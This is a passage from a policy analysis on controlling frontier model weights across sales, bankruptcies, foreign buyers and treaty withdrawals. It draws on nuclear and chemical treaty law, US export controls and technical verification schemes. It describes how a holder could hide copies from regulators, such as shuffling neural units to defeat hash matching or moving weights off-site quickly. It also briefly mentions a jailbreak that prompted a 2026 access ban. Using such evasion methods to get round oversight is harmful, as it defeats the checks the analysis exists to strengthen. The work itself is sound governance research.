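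Still, the orders are relevant to a frontier licence because they show that an American regulator has treated a trained model as something a company may have to destroy over how it was made. Jones notes that European data protection authorities have also named deletion as a possible remedy for models trained unlawfully. FTC orders usually cover a company's successors as well, although a firm that buys only some assets may dispute that it is one. Timing matters more, because Character.AI could delete its models now and swear that it had done so, whereas after closing a regulator might have to obtain deletion and a sworn statement from Smirks and Pangs, and possibly from Disney too.

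### What the buyers in 23andMe and Toysmart promised

A buyer in bankruptcy can accept much stricter terms. The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for Chapter 11 in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. It announced at the start that any bidder would have to follow its privacy policies. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won with a bid of $305 million.

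TTAM agreed to keep the existing privacy policies and to let customers delete their data or withdraw from research at any time. It also promised a privacy advisory board and two years of free identity-theft monitoring. If TTAM later sold the genetic data, the next owner would have to accept its privacy policies, which is the closest thing in these cases to a condition that binds later owners of an asset. Twenty-seven states and the District of Columbia had sued to stop any sale without customers' express consent, and some still objected to these terms, but the judge approved the sale in June 2025.

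The 23andMe sale took 113 days from filing to closing, about a month longer than Character.AI expects its own sale to take. TTAM also had a known leader and a business that depended on customers trusting it with their DNA, so it had commercial reasons to make promises. The most useful difference for an AI authority is that bidders for 23andMe knew from the beginning that they would have to follow its privacy policies, and could adjust their offers. In Character.AI's case, the states asked for conditions in October, but the company left them out of its template, and the states were still asking for them in late November.

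Toysmart, an online toy shop majority-owned by Disney, failed in 2000 and tried to sell its customer list, which included children's names and birthdays, despite having promised never to share this information. The FTC sued and reached a settlement that let Toysmart sell the list only with the whole website. The buyer had to be in a related business and take over the privacy promises. It would also have needed customers' consent before changing how it used the information Toysmart had already collected. Many states thought these terms were too lenient, and the bankruptcy judge declined to set conditions before there was a buyer.

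No such buyer appeared. In early 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 for Toysmart to destroy the list, so the creditors got some money without anyone getting the data. An AI authority could do the same with a bankrupt developer's model. If the authority or a group of member states outbid the other buyers, the trustee could delete the model and still meet its duty to the creditors. Based on the auction's figures, buying Character.AI's platform to delete its models would have cost somewhat more than $32 million. A recent frontier model would cost far more, and buying it would be worthwhile only if no other company already had a copy.

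## What happens if the buyer is in a state outside the agreement?

Smirks and Pangs, which won the auction for Character.AI's models, is a Delaware company, so American regulators can take it to court if it breaks the law after the sale. The members of an AI agreement would have much less power over a buyer in a non-member state, whose government would not have promised to admit inspectors or carry out the authority's orders. How much this matters depends mainly on where the weights are, because a government can normally send police or inspectors only within its own territory.

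### Four cases

| What happens | Where the weights are afterwards | Who could still enforce Lab A's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A sells the weights to Company C in a non-member state | Abroad, and with Lab A too unless it deletes its copies | Members can punish Lab A, but can reach Company C only through its property or business in their territory |
| Company B, from a non-member state, buys Lab A | In the member state | The member state, until a copy leaves |
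| Lab A moves its legal seat to a non-member state | In the member state | The state where the data centre is, if its law covers whoever has weights there |
| Lab A's own state leaves the agreement | In a state that is now a non-member | That state, if it wants to |

If Company C takes the weights abroad, the members can still fine Lab A or prosecute its managers for an unlawful export. But courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines and regulatory orders, so a court in Company C's country would probably not enforce a member's order to withdraw Model M. A private claim is easier to enforce abroad. Lab A could put an arbitration clause in the sale contract, and courts in more than 170 countries generally enforce arbitrators' decisions under the New York Convention of 1958. However, Lab A would have to bring the claim, and arbitrators can award money more easily than they can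 ensure that Company C has deleted the weights.

If Company B buys Lab A and leaves everything in place, the disks, the engineers and at least some of the managers remain within reach of the member state's courts. But Company B's home government may tell it to get a copy of the weights. China's intelligence law of 2017, for example, requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. As with foreign-owned reactors, the authority would have to keep the parent company out of security decisions, and would also need technical limits on copying.

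Lab A could merge into a company registered in a non-member state but keep its staff and data centre in a member state. If the agreement made each state responsible only for companies registered there, no member would then be responsible for Lab A. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most states have given up nuclear weapons, avoids this problem. Its text, published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, applies inspections to peaceful nuclear activities within a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere. An AI agreement with the same wording would still cover Lab A's data centre because it is in a member state's territory.

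If Lab A's own state leaves the agreement, the remaining members lose the government that was enforcing the licence conditions for them, even though nothing has been sold. If that government then repeals its licensing law, Lab A may have no duties left.

### Nuclear rules that follow the material

The NPT allows nuclear trade with non-members under safeguards, which are the accounting rules and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under Article III.2, a party may not provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing, using or producing it, to "any non-nuclear-weapon State" for peaceful purposes unless the material will be under safeguards. "Any" includes states that never joined, so a non-member could buy a reactor if it let the IAEA inspect the material in it.

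A United Nations conference paper of 2000 describes how the Zangger Committee, a group of exporting states, turned Article III.2 into three conditions for sales to non-members. The buyer's state must not divert the material to nuclear weapons, must accept safeguards on it, and must not re-export it to another non-member unless that state also accepts safeguards. The last condition is meant to bind the next owner through the treaty, which Lab A could not do by contract.

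Safeguards on the purchase alone let a non-member run an inspected foreign reactor and use what its engineers had learnt in an uninspected plant. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a larger club of exporters, therefore agreed to sell reactors and fuel to states without nuclear weapons only if those states had put all their nuclear material under safeguards. The 2007 version of its guidelines, published in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev.9/Part.1*, allows exceptions only in rare cases, such as when an existing plant needs supplies to operate safely. Company C's country could do something similar with Model M by admitting inspectors only to the building where it ran, while a laboratory elsewhere used its answers to train an uninspected model.

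Nuclear law also determines which state is responsible for material in transit between countries. Under the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the template for NPT safeguards agreements, the exporting state stays responsible until the receiving state takes over, which must happen by the time the material arrives. The two states agree the exact point in advance, and a country that the shipment only crosses has no responsibility for it.

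The exporting state must tell the IAEA about any shipment larger than one "effective kilogram", which is a kilogram of plutonium or a larger amount of most uranium. It must do so after the companies have signed the contract, and normally at least two weeks before the material is prepared for shipping. Smaller shipments to the same state within three months count together, so an exporter can't avoid the rule by splitting an order. Inspectors may measure and seal the material, but they may not delay it. This is close to a notice rule, which suits a system where the receiving state is usually inspected too. If the IAEA will not safeguard the material at its destination, the exporting state must arrange for the recipient to confirm the transfer within three months.

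An AI authority could copy the two weeks' notice and the agreed handover point. But it could not end the exporting state's responsibility at the handover, because Lab A might still have Model M. Two states would then be responsible for the same model, and one of them might be outside the agreement.

### Retransfer consent and rights of return

The United States requires more of its nuclear customers than the NPT does. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026), all significant American civil nuclear cooperation requires an agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, and Congress reviews each agreement. The agreement sets the terms but doesn't guarantee any sales.

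One of these terms is retransfer consent. The partner must promise not to pass American material or equipment to unauthorised people, or out of its own jurisdiction, unless the United States agrees. The promise also covers plutonium that the partner makes in an American reactor, so the United States has a say over material it never supplied. For example, Japan may need American approval before it sends used fuel of American origin to France.

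The U.S. Code's *Subsequent arrangements* governs these approvals. Before approving a transfer, the Energy Secretary must get the Secretary of State's agreement, publish a finding that the transfer will not harm American security, and wait at least 15 days. Officials may also have to assess whether safeguards at the destination are good enough. The United States decides separately on each new recipient, even though it no longer has the material.

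Section 123, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, also requires most agreements to let the United States demand the return of its material and equipment, along with any plutonium made with them, if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Similarly, under the suppliers' guidelines, the supplier and the recipient should work out another way to verify the items if the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards. A recipient that refuses should let the supplier take back the items and anything derived from them.

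Even a reactor is hard to take back. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but the reactor stayed in India and ran until 2010. Fuel is easier to take back because inspectors can check how much is left.

Returning Model M would achieve almost nothing, because Company C could keep a copy of the files and Lab A probably already had one. The authority would want Company C to delete the weights, but would then need proof of deletion. It would also have to decide whether "derived" items include models that Company C fine-tuned from Model M or trained on its answers. A nuclear supplier can at least identify the reactor that a batch of plutonium came from, but a model trained partly on Model M's answers may have had many other sources.

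Suppliers of nuclear fuel have another kind of leverage, because reactors use the fuel up. After Congress tightened export rules in 1978, the United States stopped supplying fuel to the Tarapur reactors it had built in India. India got fuel from France instead, which shows how much a cut-off depends on other exporters joining in. Model weights don't get used up, so Company C could run Model M for as long as it liked, though it would still need chips and would probably want the model's successor.

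### When a member leaves

Any party may leave the NPT under Article X if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. Under the IAEA's template, the safeguards agreement lasts only while the state is a party to the treaty, so the inspectors lose their rights when the state leaves. North Korea expelled its inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal the next month and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

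Section 123 requires a partner to guarantee safeguards on everything the United States supplies for as long as the partner has it, even if the cooperation agreement has ended. An AI agreement could similarly require each member to promise that the conditions on any model licensed during its membership will still apply after the member leaves. A departing government might ignore the promise, but the other members would have a legal claim against it and a clearer case for sanctions.

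Three months' notice is also far too long for weights, since a departing government could copy every licensed model in the country on the first day. The authority could use the notice period to order Lab A to move Model M to another member state. But the departing government could ban the export, and Lab A would then have to violate either the order or the ban.

### Three schedules for chemicals

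More depends on whether a state is a member under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by their danger and their peaceful uses.

| Schedule | Example | May a member sell it to a non-member? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use | No |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Not since 29 April 2000 |
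| 3 | Phosgene, a poison gas that industry uses to make plastics | Yes, with an end-use certificate |

The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* confirms that a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member. Both states must normally notify the convention's secretariat 30 days ahead, and the recipient may not pass the chemicals on to a third state, even if that state is also a member. This is stricter than requiring consent for retransfer, because the recipient has nobody to ask for permission.

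For the first three years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, members could sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members that gave end-use certificates. After that, they had to stop both buying from and selling to non-members, as the American rules in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* reflect. Non-members therefore had three years to join before their chemical companies lost customers and suppliers in member states.

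Under Acts Online's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a member that allows a sale of Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member must take steps to ensure that the buyer uses them only for permitted purposes. It must get a certificate from the buyer's government that states the chemicals' purpose, their quantities, and the end users' names and addresses, and promises that nobody will transfer the chemicals again. The certificate is useful mainly because a government issues it. If Company C's government had certified where Model M would be and who would use it, the members could at least complain to that government about a breach.

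Frontier models do not fit neatly into any of these schedules. Model M has as many peaceful uses as phosgene, which is a reason to rely on certificates. But a buyer would need a lot of phosgene to build an arsenal, and an odd order might make the supplier suspicious. One copy of Model M is enough for any purpose, so if a certificate proved false, the authority would have no later deliveries to stop. Judged by the harm a single breach can do, the weights belong closer to Schedule 1, while paid access over the internet is closer to Schedule 3 because Lab A can cut it off.

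### America's control on weights and its removal

Until November 2026, American regulations contained a control on sending closed weights abroad, though the government never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, created it in January 2025. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of certain advanced models to any destination if the developer had not published them.

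According to Freshfields' *AI Models, Chips, and Data Centers Targeted* (2025), the control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not published weights or closed models less powerful than the best published one. It would have covered Model M, but a rival could have ended the control on it by publishing the weights of a more powerful model.

Companies based in 18 listed allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could receive weights without a separate application if they stored them in a facility that met security rules. BIS would normally have refused any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was elsewhere. The control also covered weights that companies produced abroad with certain American technology, so Lab A might have remained covered if it had moved both its legal seat and its training overseas.

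The control was weaker where a foreign parent already owned an American company. Giving weights to a customer inside the United States is not ordinarily an export, even if the customer can then send them to its parent. BIS responded with guidance, described by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), that warned American cloud providers to watch for signs of diversion when they trained an advanced model for a foreign company's American subsidiary and gave the subsidiary the weights.

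Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, which it said would stifle innovation and damage diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). BIS formally removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

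The November rule did not replace it with a new control on weights. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a measure against companies that get round chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster explains that this control applies to whoever has the chips, including someone who took no part in the original purchase, and to a data centre that takes on such a customer later. American export law can evidently attach a condition to an asset that binds later owners.

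The chip rule would do little to stop a buyer that already had Model M from using it. Its threshold is 12 million units of BIS's measure of processing power, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If Model M has a trillion parameters and takes up two terabytes, 25 of those chips have enough memory to hold it. The rule could stop a Chinese company from renting enough foreign chips to serve millions of customers, but a small team could use the model privately and stay far below the threshold.

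Countries also disagree about whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, says that BIS has historically not treated foreigners' use of software on an American server as an export if they cannot download it. According to Azman, remote access can count as an export in the United Kingdom if the model contains controlled technology. An international agreement would need a single rule, or Lab A could serve customers in non-member states from the most lenient member.

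### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to two models without relying on the dormant control on weights. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to it and to Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order arrived at 5:21 pm and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not separate Americans from everyone else, so it switched off both models for all customers.

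Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. It replied that the technique had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could find too. On 26 June the government let a small group of vetted users use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

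HSF Kramer calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. It cites a press report that the restrictions may have been illegal. Anthropic chose to negotiate, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everybody and used export law because it was convenient. It criticises the decision as arbitrary, made without a testing process or an agreed threshold.

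An order to cut off foreign users works only if the developer can switch off their access. A member state that wanted to keep this power would therefore have a strong reason to allow access over the internet but forbid the sale of weights.

A ban based on nationality is also a poor way to separate members from non-members. As worded, the directive barred a Canadian engineer in San Francisco but not an American living in a country hostile to the United States. If Lab A had foreign nationals on its security team, a similar order could bar some of the people guarding Model M.

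### Investment screening

Export controls apply to what leaves the country, so they do little to restrict a foreign company that buys Lab A and leaves the weights in place. Governments screen foreign investments to deal with such purchases. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. It can negotiate security conditions, and the President can block a deal or order the buyer to sell the business.

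Bankruptcy does not exempt a sale from this review. A123 Systems, a battery maker that had won a federal grant of about $249 million, filed for Chapter 11 in October 2012. The American arm of Wanxiang, a Chinese car-parts company, won the auction that December with a bid of about $257 million, and several members of Congress objected. The bankruptcy judge approved the sale within days, but Wanxiang still needed approval from CFIUS, which cleared the purchase in late January 2013. The purchase excluded A123's US military business, which Navitas, an American company, bought for $2.25 million.

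Splitting the company gave the creditors a high price and kept the military contracts away from the Chinese buyer. Lab A could also sell its government contracts separately, but nobody can yet reliably remove the dangerous abilities from Model M and sell the rest. Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to use an ability, but a buyer with the weights can undo this with further training.

CFIUS may also have no power over a sale of the weights alone. It reviews investments in businesses, and a set of files without staff or customers may not count as a business. Foreign investors must notify CFIUS in advance of some deals if the American company makes technology that would need an export licence to reach them. Since the export control was removed in November, a frontier model's weights no longer meet that test automatically. Unless Company C was under sanctions or in an embargoed country,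 it might be able to buy Model M without an export licence or a CFIUS review. BIS could still write to Lab A and demand an export licence for that sale, if it knew about the sale in time.

British screening would cover more of these deals, because it extends to assets and intellectual-property rights. Azman describes a 2022 order that stopped the University of Manchester from licensing imaging technology with possible military uses to a Chinese company. This was the first time the government had prohibited a deal that involved only intellectual property. It could also prohibit Company D's licence to use Model M.

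China has applied its rules to a company that had moved its headquarters abroad. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, was founded by Chinese entrepreneurs and moved from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced that December that it would buy the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's Ministry of Commerce said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports, technology transfers and overseas investment. In April the Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it.

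Manus built its agents largely on other companies' models, so we can learn little about frontier weights from the case. But it shows that a state can keep influence over a company that has moved its legal seat elsewhere, at least while the company's founders, staff or earlier research remain connected to that state. The order came about four months after the announcement. A buyer can still return shares after that long, but its engineers will remember what they have read. If the purchase had included weights, the Chinese authorities would have had no easy way to check whether the buyer had kept copies.

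### Does exclusion drive outsiders away?

All these rules shut some countries out, and critics argue that this makes those countries harder to control. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that the June directive will push other governments to build their own models. It cites the European Commission's plans for home-grown AI and a British group, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, that wants to build a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Poorer countries may instead turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

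If that happened, the authority would have kept Model M out of a non-member state, but a model without any conditions would have taken its place. The state would also have less reason to join the agreement later, because it would already have paid for its own alternative. However, RUSI's evidence is mostly announcements, and Europe wanted its own AI industry long before June 2026. Training a frontier model is also very expensive, so a state that wants one may not build one.

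One argument for excluding outside states is that it gives them a reason to join. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises parties the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology, and nearly every state has joined, though most had security reasons as well. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better example because the threat was commercial. American chemical companies feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars in exports a year if the United States stayed outside, so they lobbied the Senate to approve the convention. The Senate did so in April 1997, five days before the convention came into force.

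India's experience supports both sides. It never joined the NPT and for decades struggled to buy reactors and fuel, but it built its own reactors and nuclear weapons. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule that a customer must have all its nuclear material under safeguards. In return, India put more of its civilian reactors under inspection, though it kept its weapons. Exclusion had made India want a deal, but the deal also showed other outsiders that a large enough country might get the benefits without joining.

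A reward for joining an agreement works only if states outside it can earn the reward. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the January 2025 control was supposed to give destinations "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations" access to the best American models. But BIS would normally have refused to license weights to any company based outside its list of allies, however good the company's security. Poland, an EU and NATO member, was not on the list, and the rule set out no steps it could take to be added. The Trump administration's complaint about diplomatic damage was therefore reasonable, but it does not apply to an agreement that any state can join by accepting the inspections.

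The value of the reward also depends on the alternatives. States that couldn't buy Schedule 2 chemicals from members had few other suppliers, because most of the large producers had joined. But a state that can't buy Model M can download an open-weight model that may be only months behind it. If the countries that publish such models stay outside the agreement, other outsiders lose fairly little by being excluded.

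Members could make the exclusion less strict by letting non-members use Model M over the internet while keeping the weights in member states. Most customers need only this access, and the authority could still order Lab A to end it. But foreign governments saw in June 2026 that hospitals, banks and ministries could lose such a service in an evening. They would probably want a promise of notice and a right of appeal before they gave up on building their own models.

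## How could a regulator know who still has a copy?

A rule that keeps weights inside member states works only if the authority can tell where the weights are. Selling Model M to Company C also leaves two copies unless Lab A deletes its own. Company C can confirm delivery by running the model, but nobody can confirm the deletion as directly.

Copying is also quick. Developers can compress weights from two bytes per parameter to one, which would halve Model M, with its trillion parameters, to one terabyte. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives about the same size for the best open-weight models. A terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so a link that carries 10 gigabits per second moves it in

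8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. An inspector who visited once a month would be very unlikely to see it happen.

### Where the copies are

Lab A may not know how many copies it has. Barnett points out that training a frontier model spreads copies of the weights across many chips, and that developers save many checkpoints, or snapshots of the weights, during training. A late checkpoint may be almost as capable as the finished model. Running the model creates more copies. If 25 chips hold one copy of Model M, a service that uses 10,000 chips has 400 copies in memory. Those are lost when the power goes off, but copies on disk remain. Lab A will also have backups, and good practice is to keep these in a different building from the originals.

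Other companies may have copies too. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers several developers' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that each developer's models run in a dedicated account that the developer cannot access. This protects customers' data, but it would also prevent Lab A from deleting Model M from Bedrock itself. Lab A would have to ask AWS to delete it and trust AWS's word that it had. According to AWS documentation, when a customer fine-tunes a model, AWS creates a private copy for that customer, who can encrypt it with their own key. A popular model could have thousands of these copies.

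Company D has a copy under its intellectual-property licence, and Lab A may also have given the files to outside evaluators. Evaluators don't always need the files. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes tests inside secure hardware that would run only code both sides had approved, without showing either side the other's secrets.

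### An inventory of hashes

The authority could begin by making Lab A list every copy, its location and the person responsible for it. Each entry would include a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a different one. OpenSSF (2025), an industry group for open-source security, has published a format that would suit such a list. It records the hash of each file in a model and adds a digital signature, so that anyone can detect a later change to the files or the list.

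With this inventory, the authority could check that Company C received the model the authority had approved, and that the copy in the inspected data centre was the one on the list. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar comparison inside secure hardware, to show that a company deploys the same model evaluators tested. But an inventory contains only the copies that somebody has declared.

Searching for undeclared copies by their hashes would catch only careless people. Company C could change one parameter in a trillion by a tiny amount, and the model would behave as before but its hash would no longer match. It could also shuffle the units inside a layer of the neural network, along with their connections. The units have no natural order, so this would not change the model's answers in any way that matters.

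Statistical tests are harder to evade. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes ways to tell from two models' weights whether one derives from the other, and confirms that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Meta's Llama 2. For *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), researchers shuffled units in fine-tuned versions of four small open models. This removed more than 93% of the signal from a simple measure of similarity but hardly changed the researchers' own measure. An inspector who found a suspicious model on Company E's servers could therefore probably establish that it came from Model M, unless someone had put much more effort into disguising it.

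An inspector who can only put questions to the suspicious model may still be able to tell from its answers whether it came from the original. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that sends many random prompts to both models and checks whether they agree more often than unrelated models would. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers more exact tests, but they require the original developer's training data, and either a lot of text from the suspicious model or retraining several other models. If Lab A had gone bankrupt, it might not have the staff or money to run these tests.

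All these tests need a suspected copy to examine, so they would not find one on a drive in somebody's desk. They also could not show whether a leaked copy came from Lab A or Company C, since both had the same weights. Lab A could make different small, harmless changes to each recipient's copy so that a leak could be traced to its source, but a recipient who expected this could try to remove the changes by fine-tuning.

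### Proofs of erasure

Since 2010, computer scientists have designed ways for a device to prove that it has wiped its memory. In the simplest version, the inspector sends the device as much random data as it can hold, then asks for an answer that depends on all of it. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that answers correctly has no room left for its old contents. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines a successful erasure as one in which the inspector's data fills all the device's writable memory at some point in the exchange.

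This definition covers only a single device. Lab A's server would pass even if it had sent Model M to another computer a minute earlier. The other computer could also help the server to cheat, by holding the random data and working out the answer. Most earlier methods therefore assumed that the device was cut off from outside help, according to *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024). The paper's own methods require only that the connection to the helper be slow, because the inspector can time the replies.

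The methods for proving erasure come from work on cheap connected devices, whose owners want to remove malicious software. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) tested seven of them on three small controllers, and the slower ones took several seconds. The largest controller had 440 kilobytes of memory, and Model M is more than two million times that size. Some methods guarantee only partial erasure, covering 90% of the memory in one of the paper's examples. None is designed to stop a forensic laboratory that has the device from recovering erased data.

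The amount of storage in a data centre would alone be a serious obstacle. If Lab A had 100 petabytes of storage, filling it with random data over a 10-gigabit link would take about two and a half years. Inspectors could use more links or have the device generate the data from a short message, though the second method requires more computing.

Newer cryptographic proofs also cannot rule out that someone kept a copy. *ZK-APEX* (2025) lets users prove, without revealing the weights, that they have altered a model on their device to forget certain data as instructed. It does not prove that they deleted the old version, so they may still have an archived copy.

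### Supervised deletion

An inspector can instead watch in person as Lab A's staff overwrite or shred the drives. The July draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), from the American standards agency NIST, defines a successful wipe as one that makes the data infeasible to recover for a given level of effort. If Lab A has always kept the files encrypted, its staff can just destroy the key, which makes a terabyte unreadable almost instantly. The final version (NIST, 2025) clarifies when this may be acceptable for keys that a company manages outside the storage device. But destroying the key won't work if anyone has another copy of it or an unencrypted copy of the weights.

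Inspections need no new technology, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can confirm that they saw particular drives destroyed, but little else. Barnett considers verified deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Even if Lab A had kept tamper-proof records throughout training, it could have extracted the weights from its own hardware much more easily than an outsider could.

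Barnett is writing about rival states and catastrophically dangerous models, where one hidden copy would defeat an agreement. In an ordinary company sale, a regulator could settle for less certainty. It could make Lab A's managers swear that they had deleted every copy, prosecute them if they lied, and protect employees who reported a hidden one. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for a wide range of AI rules. This seems right for a large company, since an undeclared model is of little use unless several people work with it. Their view is less reassuring if the seller is a government, or if one engineer took a copy home.

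Records of network traffic would also help. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose taps on every data cable into and out of a data centre. The taps would store hashes of the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any of them. If a terabyte had left Lab A's building the week before the deletion, Lab A would have to account for it. The system is still a design, though the researchers expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The authority would have to install the taps before Lab A trained the model, and they would not detect weights carried out on a portable drive.

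### Leaving the weights with a custodian

The buyer might not need to hold the model's files. An independent custodian could keep Model M in its own data centre and run it for whoever owned it. After Lab A's sale to Company C, the weights would stay where they were and the custodian would take instructions from Company C instead. Scher and Thiergart consider a similar approach promising for monitoring the use of models, in which strong security keeps the weights inside a data centre that the authority watches closely. If Company C broke a condition, the custodian could cut off its access without having to recover a copy.

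But a custodian controls only the copies it receives. To cover checkpoints and backups, custody would have to start during training, when Lab A's engineers change the model every day and would least want another company involved. A custodian that served several developers would also be attractive to thieves. If the owner became insolvent, somebody else would have to keep paying the custodian.

Software companies already deposit source code with escrow agents, usually so that customers can get a copy if the supplier fails. An AI custodian would mainly have to prevent others from getting a copy, so the authority could reuse the escrow agents' paperwork but few of their security measures.

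### Weights that run only on approved chips

Encryption could give the authority similar control while Company C kept the files in its own building. Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing does this inside a sealed-off part of the processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. A sale could then go like this:

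1. Lab A encrypts Model M and gives Company C the encrypted files, which are useless by themselves.
2. Company C tells the authority which chips it will use, and the authority approves them along with the data centre.
3. Each chip sends an attestation to a key service, which checks it against the approved list.
4. The key service sends the chip the decryption key, locked so that only that chip can open it.
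5. Lab A deletes its unencrypted copies under supervision, and the service stops sending keys to Lab A's chips.

*Tessera* (2026), a reference design for small devices, shows how the fourth step can work. The manufacturer builds a different private key into each chip, where no software can read it. The developer encrypts each model with its own key, then encrypts that key so that only the chosen chip's private key can unlock it.

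If Company C resold the files to Company E, Company E could not run them until the authority had approved its chips. Lab A's contract with Company C could not block Company E in this way. Company D could also run Model M on its own machines without being able to read or copy the weights.

The authority would need a way to end permission as well as grant it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that work fully only while they have a valid digital permit. Each permit is valid for one chip, allows a set amount of computing and has a serial number so that nobody can use it twice. When the permit runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner gets another. If Company C needed a new permit every week, the authority could enforce an order to withdraw Model M by not sending the next one. Shorter permits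 would make withdrawal faster, but a fault in the permit system would then stop lawful users sooner. A permit that limited computing rather than time would not expire while Company C kept the chip switched off.

Only some of this technology exists. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, report that major chipmakers and cloud providers already offer confidential computing, and that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working to use it for running models at scale. There is still no common standard for checking attestations from different makers' chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that Intel already sells digital licences that unlock features on some of its chips, but they say research on similar permits for governing AI is at an early stage.

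Current chips may also not be secure enough. Scher and Thiergart doubt that they could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and in this case the attacker may be the chip's owner. Gekker and colleagues recommend developing a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights, do all the computing inside and release only the answers. They think it is probably several years from production. The processor they propose could run a model but not fine-tune it, so it would suit some buyers poorly.

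*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two ways to tie a model more closely to its hardware. One makes the weights work correctly only on a matching chip. The other, which the company Taalas already uses, builds the weights permanently into the chip's circuits. Inspectors could count and seal such chips, as they do with nuclear material. But the chip's maker needs the weights to design it, so at least one ordinary copy must exist first.

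Lab A's own copies are the main weakness in all these schemes. The schemes can stop Company C from ever having readable weights, but Lab A had readable weights during training, unless it trained the model inside secure hardware from the beginning. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in a paper on confidential computing, which covers only the period when a model is running and not, for example, insecure backups. Company C could also train a similar model on Model M's answers, which no lock on the original weights would prevent.

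An international agreement would have to decide who holds the keys. Gekker and colleagues explain that in current systems the hardware maker manages them by default. Other member states might not want an American chipmaker, and through it the American government, to be able to switch off their models. The authority could split control of the keys so that several members had to approve each release, but then a few of them could block a lawful sale.

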